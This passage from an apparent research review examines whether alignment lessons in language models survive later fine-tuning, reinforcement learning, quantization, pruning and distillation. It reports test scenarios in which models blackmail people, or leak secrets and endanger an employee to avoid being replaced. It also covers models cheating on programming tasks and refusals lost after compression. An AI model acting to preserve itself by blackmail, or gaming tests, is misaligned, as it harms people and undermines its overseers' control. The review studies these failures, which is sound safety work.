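A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, comes closer to separating them. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data and varied only which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model sometimes blackmailed people in a contrived test and often doubted that the year was 2026. With the original Olmo answers, written by other models, both behaviors largely disappeared.

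Whether the model learned to blackmail depended on 540 prompts, about 5 per cent of its fine-tuning examples, where one of the answers involved playing a role. The model learned to blackmail when only those prompts had Gemini answers, but not when only those had Olmo answers. This strongly supports the fourth view, because the pretrained model was the same in both cases.

However, deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The model still learned to blackmail if the remaining answers came from Gemini. The researchers don't know whether it learned milder forms of the behavior from the other answers or inferred a whole character from them. A third trait depended partly on pretraining. When told repeatedly that it was wrong, the Gemini model expressed more negative emotion than an Olmo model fine-tuned on the same data.

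### Documents that explain later examples

Later training can also strengthen what a model learned from documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, which sets out how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that follow the specification.

Their simplest experiment used opinions about cheese. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B each trained on documents about a different specification. In one specification, the assistant liked certain cheeses because they were affordable, and in the other, because they were associated with America. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first model favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American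 positions on politics. Models that had trained on the documents but not the conversations showed these values less strongly.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and found a less consistent effect. They wanted to know whether documents change what a model learns from the conversations, or simply add an effect of their own. To find out, they calculated

(score with both) − (score with conversations only) − (score with documents only) + (score with neither).

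A positive result means the combination has a larger effect than the two separate effects added together. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect.

Li and colleagues also tested more serious behaviour, using scenarios in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. The fine-tuning conversations were simple exchanges without tools or long tasks. The table shows how often two 32-billion-parameter models took a harmful action.

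| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents and report that neither stage alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. This is much clearer for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3, where the conversations alone reduced the rate to 14 per cent. When Baines and colleagues retested the released Qwen3 models, they measured 14 per cent without the documents and 11 per cent with them.

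The advantage also shrank as fine-tuning grew. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed and increased the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach the same misalignment rate. But when Qwen3 trained on enough conversations with written reasoning, its misalignment rate fell to near zero with or without the documents. They say the method might add little to very long reasoning training, but both models scored almost perfectly on the test, so it can't show whether one is still better.

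### Claude's constitution and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues found a lasting benefit in Claude models. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AI characters, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail. The general conversations that followed mainly taught the model the chat format.

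To see whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One trained only on general examples. The other three also trained on the constitution documents, and two of those three also trained on high-quality conversations about harmlessness or the model's values. The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning. They report that the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing admirable behaviour.

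This reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning questions. The Claude result therefore shows that the benefit can survive further training towards the same behaviour, but not that it would survive long training on other things.

The same research shows that fine-tuning can greatly reduce misaligned actions without any documents. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in situations very like the test. The rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well as 85 million tokens of such examples.

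Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unrelated situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low score on such a test after later training may therefore reflect a narrow correction, while what the model learned earlier still affects its behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this in Sonnet 4, which was more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

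### A value that faded during ordinary fine-tuning

In the experiments on Claude, later training either taught good behaviour or was very brief. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) studied later training unrelated to the value taught earlier. The paper used compassion for animals as that value because ordinary alignment training rarely mentions it. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both were then trained on general instructions unrelated to animals. The table gives their scores on a test of moral reasoning about animals.

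| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 52% |

The documents' advantage was almost gone after 2,500 examples and had disappeared by 5,000. The documents contained about 5.1 million tokens and the answers only 0.2 million, so the first row isn't a fair test of the two formats. The scores also partly reflect how well a model answers questions in general, which may be why the second column rises.

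Some of the effect of pretraining lasted. In a separate comparison, a model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after general fine-tuning.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and they suggest this is why their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues. That can't be the whole explanation, because general fine-tuning still greatly reduced the model's compassion in another of their experiments, which started from the version of Llama without instruction training. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tokens of alignment data, which may be another reason.

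### Which later examples removed a preference

Baines and colleagues varied the later training more systematically than anyone else. Their main model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 110 billion parameters and trained on 190 million tokens. Half of those tokens were about AI clerks, who followed the invented charter in one version of the data and always picked the cheapest crew in another. Every model then trained on 100 million tokens of general instructions and, in most runs, on 8,192 examples of the clerk's task. The table shows how often each model followed the charter when it conflicted with picking the cheapest crew.

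| Examples of the task | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 16% | 19% |
| Both motives give the same answer | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| Same, but 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| Same, but 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

General instruction training left the preference in place, and training on examples that fit both motives made it much clearer. Before training on these examples, the models often failed to give a usable answer. Afterwards, the documents largely determined which motive each model followed, even though all the models had trained on the same examples.

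Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit was enough to overturn the effect of midtraining on the charter. Increasing the midtraining to 1 billion tokens raised charter choices after this later training only from 13 to 17 per cent. The 164 examples may have had so much influence because they were the only ones that revealed which motive the trainers wanted. They also reduced charter choices from 37 to 5 per cent in the model trained on unrelated text. The profit documents had a more lasting effect. When 2 per cent of the examples favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents followed it 38 per cent of the time, about half as often as the model trained on unrelated text.

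The documents also lost most of their benefit when 10 per cent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 per cent favoured profit and the rest fitted both.

The overturned model retained its knowledge of the charter. In conversation, its answers about the clauses were about as accurate as those of the model that still followed them, and it was about as likely to state a preference for rules over profit. A developer who only interviewed the two models would have thought them equally well aligned. They differed only when assigning crews. The overturned model's choices had also become sensitive to price, so it followed the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive.

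In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, reinforcement learning had a different effect from fine-tuning, even though both used cases where the two motives agreed. After fine-tuning, the charter documents still clearly affected the model's choices. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the model chose profit slightly more than half the time, whatever it had read, and the charter documents gave an advantage of only about 8 percentage points. When the model reasoned in writing, the documents had a moderate effect at first, which reinforcement learning reduced slightly.

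The charter is an artificial case, but Baines and colleagues also repeated a test with Li and colleagues' specification, replacing some of the fine-tuning conversations with ones that contradict it. Replacing 2 per cent raised Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6 to 31 per cent if the model had trained on the documents. Without the documents, the rate reached 65 per cent. At 20 per cent, the model trained on the documents returned to 67 per cent, its rate before any alignment training. Qwen3 changed more slowly and returned to its starting level only when 80 per cent of the conversations contradicted the specification. In this test, the documents gave limited protection against a few bad examples.

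### Why a model might drift back

A theory based on data compression offers a general reason for later training to undo alignment. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) uses how well a model compresses a dataset as a measure of what it has kept from it. Suppose a model trains on a very large pretraining dataset, then on a small alignment dataset, and then on something else. According to the theory, the last stage changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

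change for alignment data / change for pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of alignment data.

Olmo 3 had about 130 times as much pretraining data as post-training data. If the theory applied directly, further training would disturb what the model learned in post-training about 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The model would drift back towards its pretraining, a tendency called elasticity.

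In their experiments, elasticity grew stronger with larger models and more pretraining data. This can be compatible with Marek and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less of their pretraining, because a model that retains its pretraining more strongly may lose the effects of later training more easily. The theory depends on an assumption about how the training data is distributed, and the researchers didn't test elasticity throughout a model's training.

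The argument seems to favour putting alignment data into pretraining, the part a model keeps best, although alignment data is a small dataset there too. If it makes up one per cent of the text and counts as a separate dataset, later training should disturb it about 100 times as much as the rest of the pretraining data. That should still be only a tenth as much as later training would disturb a fine-tuning set one-tenth its size.

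Such drift may or may not do harm, depending partly on whether the rest of the pretraining text supports or contradicts the lesson. These implications are inferences, because *Language Models Resist Alignment* is about alignment training after pretraining.

Compression also does not measure conduct. The model whose charter preference Baines and colleagues overturned could still recall the clauses, so it had probably kept most of what it needed to predict the charter documents, but it acted on a different motive. A model can therefore stop following a principle without drifting far in the theory's sense.

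### A small share of examples in the later stage

If later training has so much influence, a developer could put the rare alignment data there instead. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI without first training the model on synthetic documents. They replaced 5 per cent of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with realistic conversations and rewarded answers that showed traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on the ordinary mixture alone, using the same amount of computation.

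The model with the 5 per cent did better on 44 of 53 tests that the team had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. The tests covered deception, cheating at programming and health advice, among other things.

In a stricter version, every conversation in the 5 per cent was about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, it scored 40 per cent for not cheating, while the comparison model scored 14 per cent. OpenAI's alignment documents had made no consistent difference on such tasks.

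The reward mattered more than the subject of the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and it did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven of them.

The trained model was also harder to corrupt. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 8 points, while the score of a model that had not been through reinforcement learning fell by 36. This comparison can't show whether the protection came from the beneficial traits or from reinforcement learning in general.

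The alignment data still had an effect even though ordinary tasks made up 95 per cent of the mixture. This is some evidence that models do not ignore a small share of alignment data, but the model was capable and had presumably learned what honesty means long before, so it may have needed little extra capacity. The researchers did not test how the effect changes with model size.

### What could explain the conflicting results

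The studies differ most clearly in how later training related to the earlier documents.

| Study | Earlier documents | Later training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Choices made by fictional AI systems | Reasoning tasks | Remained only on similar questions |
| Li and colleagues | A specification and its reasons | Conversations that follow it | Large, but smaller after more fine-tuning |
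| Kutasov and colleagues | A constitution and stories | Rewards for harmless behaviour | Lasted |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Compassion for animals | Unrelated instructions | Mostly faded |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter | Examples that fit two motives | Grew stronger |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter | Same, with 2% against the charter | Mostly disappeared |

The documents had the most lasting effect when later training supported them or left the model to infer the motive. Even a few contrary examples could overturn that effect. Results were mixed when later training was about something else. The animal documents lost most of their effect on the main test, but the charter preference survived 100 million tokens of general instructions, and the benefit Tice and colleagues found survived safety training aimed at other problems.

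Other differences could matter as much. OpenAI's documents described what an AI did in particular scenarios, while the specification and constitution documents covered general principles and the reasons for them. Li and colleagues' agent scenarios were far from their fine-tuning conversations, but their specification directly discussed the fear of being shut down. Some teams used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, a change that weakened the charter even when the examples favoured neither motive.

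One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would train copies of one pretrained model on scenario documents, documents that explain principles, or ordinary text of the same length. Each copy would then get the same amount of later training, which would support the principles, not address them, or contradict them in a fixed number of examples. Half the runs would use fine-tuning and half reinforcement learning. The researchers would test every model on familiar and unfamiliar situations before and after the later training. If the documents never helped in unfamiliar situations, the model failed to generalize from them, but if they helped only before the later training, that training removed the effect.

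A smaller first step would be to give Li and colleagues' models reasoning training like OpenAI's, with no further alignment data. If they still behaved well as agents, the content of the documents or the supporting conversations would be the likely reason. If they didn't, long reasoning training would be the more likely cause of OpenAI's result.

Neither experiment would settle what happens to rare material in a small model. A model might more easily lose what it learned from one per cent of the text, spread over the whole of pretraining, than what it learned in a concentrated midtraining stage. To test that, researchers would have to add the same long post-training to a pretraining experiment with several model sizes.

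## What is lost when a trained model is made smaller

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Shrinking a model is also a separate test of the capacity view. If a model holds rare lessons more weakly than common ones, it should lose the rare ones first when it is shrunk.

Pruning deletes parameters, individually or in whole layers. Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely. Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits. A 4-bit copy rounds each parameter to one of 16 values and is about a quarter of the size. Distillation trains a smaller model on the original's outputs.

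### Stored facts go before general skills

Early evidence came from image recognition. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained networks to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object and pruned them by different amounts. Removing half of the parameters lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7 to 75.9 per cent, but 170 kinds gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average, and the losses were larger than the gains. Removing 90 per cent still left overall accuracy at 72.6 per cent but affected 637 kinds. Storing parameters in 8 bits affected between 119 and 144 kinds.

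The study doesn't show that rarity itself made the photographs vulnerable, because they were also difficult, though the researchers describe this as damage to the long tail of uncommon cases. They identified images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed, and asked 85 people to describe a sample. About 44 per cent of these images required telling apart very similar objects, compared with 9 per cent of other images, and 20 per cent had a wrong or inadequate label. The unpruned networks classified only 40 per cent of them correctly.

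Recall of facts declines early when a language model is made smaller. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models with up to 33 billion parameters. Models answering trivia questions from memory lost over 5 per cent of their accuracy when more than 30 per cent of their parameters were removed. When the prompt contained the answer, or examples from which to work out a rule, the researchers could remove around 60 per cent of the parameters before accuracy fell that far. They found the same difference between large and small models trained separately, so in this respect pruning a model resembles training one with less capacity.

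Later work found similar results. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads made models reproduce far less of their training text word for word but preserved their general command of language.

This order fits the prediction that a small model loses arbitrary exceptions before general dispositions. It also suggests putting the exceptions in a compressed model's prompt, but that may not be reliable. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, found that pruned models controlling household devices lost specific details given in their context before they lost the general intent of a request.

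### Whether rarer knowledge goes first

The closest test of rarity is a study of vocabulary. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) asked models with 350 million to 14 billion parameters to define 429 rare English words, before and after quantization. At the lowest precision, usually about 2.6 bits per parameter, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20 to 67 per cent fewer correct definitions. Most could still put the words into fluent sentences. For example, one compressed model wrote about taking a dirge through Europe, although it denied that "dirge" was an English word.

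The models kept a larger share of their definitions of common words than of rare ones. The model that could no longer define "dirge" lost 44 per cent of its definitions of rare words and 12 per cent of its definitions of common words. In six of the eight smallest models, the loss was significantly greater for rare words. Rarity also mattered within the list of rare words. One model with 1.2 billion parameters lost 51 per cent of its definitions for the rarest third of the list and 21 per cent for the least rare third.

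Most models above 3 billion parameters lost little, although three builds of that size or slightly larger stopped working. In the standard 4-bit format, no model with at least a billion parameters lost a significant number of definitions. These results roughly fit the measured capacity of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, since four bits can hold that much information and 2.6 bits may not. The comparison is only suggestive, because rounding doesn't reorganize a model's knowledge to fit the remaining space.

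Facts about people and places show a different pattern. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The compressed models were still more accurate about popular subjects than about obscure ones, but they had lost a larger share of their correct answers about the popular ones. In one mild case, a pruned model lost 19 per cent of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38 to 40 per cent of those about better-known ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

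The two studies' results may differ because of model size, since Singh and colleagues also found little rare-word loss at 8 or 9 billion parameters. Models may also answer some questions about obscure subjects correctly by guessing, such as inferring a person's nationality from a surname, rather than by recalling a stored fact.

Either result is consistent with the capacity view. In the knapsack account, a fact's rarity determines whether a model stores it at all, but not necessarily how firmly. Compression can't remove what a model never learned, so studying compression reveals little about the rarest material.

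### Refusals before and after compression

Most research on safety after compression counts refusals of harmful requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When quantized to 4 bits, the models complied with harmful requests 2.6 percentage points more often on average. Four models refused significantly less often, and none refused significantly more often. No model's score on a test of truthfulness changed significantly.

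Within one family, larger models lost more, contrary to what the capacity view would suggest. Failures to refuse rose by 4 points at 135 million parameters, 10 points at 360 million and 18.5 points at 1.7 billion. The smallest model may have lost the least because it refused less often to begin with.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit and 8-bit copies. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45 per cent of prompts designed to trick it into harmful answers, while its 4-bit copy complied with 35 per cent. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. When the experimenter supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the original Qwen2.5 3B continued it 18 per cent of the time and its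 4-bit copy 24 per cent. The third model showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. It compares several formats across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers, and AWQ and GPTQ are two other ways of choosing how to round. For each format, the table gives the largest change in refusals for any model. An AI judge labelled the refusals.

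| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 4 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 6 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 6 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 points |

The number of bits does not by itself determine what a model keeps. Within GGUF, larger changes appeared only below 4 bits, but AWQ and GPTQ did far more damage at 4 bits than GGUF did at 2. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B, which lost more than 60 points on the study's direct measure of refusal with either AWQ or GPTQ, while the quality of its text improved. Abbas and colleagues stored the same model in 4 bits with another method and found a change of 0.4 points.

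*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) reports that a Llama model kept its safety scores even when quantized to 2 bits with a method called AQLM.

The effect on social bias is less clear. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), three models reduced to 4 bits gave stereotyped answers to 2.5–5.6 per cent of the questions they had previously answered without bias. At 3 bits, they did so for 6–21 per cent. Counting only the answers that got worse can overstate the harm. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, the judged result changed for 3–10 per cent of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate stayed about the same.

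Pruning whole layers does broader damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models kept at most 7 per cent of their scores in mathematics and in calling software functions. They kept more of their safety score, 29 to 64 per cent after correction for chance. This score rewards refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones.

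Removing the right parameters can make a model refuse more often. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes how pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour raised a model's refusal rate on one test from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent.

### Rarity, shallow training or general damage

None of these studies links the safety behaviour a model lost to how rare that behaviour was in its training data. Refusals are a poor test of whether rarity matters, because post-training usually contains many of them. A better test would use Minder and colleagues' models, whose pretraining text cited some articles of a constitution far more often than others. Researchers could quantize those models and check whether they first lose what they learned about the least-cited articles.

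Another possible cause is that post-training changes a model so little that rounding undoes the change. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites research in which quantized models recovered up to 83 per cent of the sensitive information that earlier training had taught them to withhold. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this did not predict which copies would stop refusing.

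However, a model's behaviour can shift even when the change from fine-tuning survives. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examined models that had acquired a preference for pandas in fine-tuning. Two 4-bit quantisation methods each preserved more than 99 per cent of the change that fine-tuning had made to the parameters, yet one strengthened the preference and the other weakened it. Reducing the precision of the final layer alone to 3 bits cut the preference from 53–56 to 41–42 per cent, even though fine-tuning had not changed that layer.

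A behaviour may be fragile because the model favours it only slightly over the alternatives. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied quantization in reward models, which score answers for use in preference training. Of the decisions that changed, the original model had made between 89 and 100 per cent by a narrow margin. Narrow margins don't necessarily mean that the relevant training data was rare, since a particular case can be close even after many examples of the same lesson.

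General damage explains some of the losses, especially after pruning, where safety declined along with most other abilities. It fits the 4-bit results less well. When Kaya added random errors the same size as the real rounding errors to the parameters, refusals barely changed on average. Reversing the real errors reversed their effect. Real errors at half their normal size left Llama's predictions of ordinary text almost unchanged but reduced its compliance with harmful prompts by 5.8 points. The pattern of the rounding errors therefore seems to matter more than the amount of precision lost.

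Refusals can also fall sharply when every parameter is intact. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests that reduced the precision of only the KV cache, the model's working memory of the current text. Gemma 2 9B refused 73 per cent of harmful requests both normally and with a 4-bit cache, but only 13 per cent with a 2-bit cache. A loss of refusals therefore doesn't show that a model has lost what it learned in training.

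### What a student model learns from its teacher

Distillation trains the smaller model on a new set of examples, in which a particular behaviour may again be rare. If the developer's prompts seldom lead the larger model to show that behaviour, the smaller one gets few examples of it, however well the larger one learned it.

The smaller model can also lose good behaviour it already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made safety-trained models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Developers could miss this because evaluations focus on whether the smaller model keeps the larger one's abilities, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes. The same paper cites evidence that models can pick up a trait from another model's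 outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to it, so some dispositions may carry over without direct examples.

A developer can choose the prompts, though, and can use them to make a lesson common in the smaller model's training even if it was rare in the larger model's pretraining.
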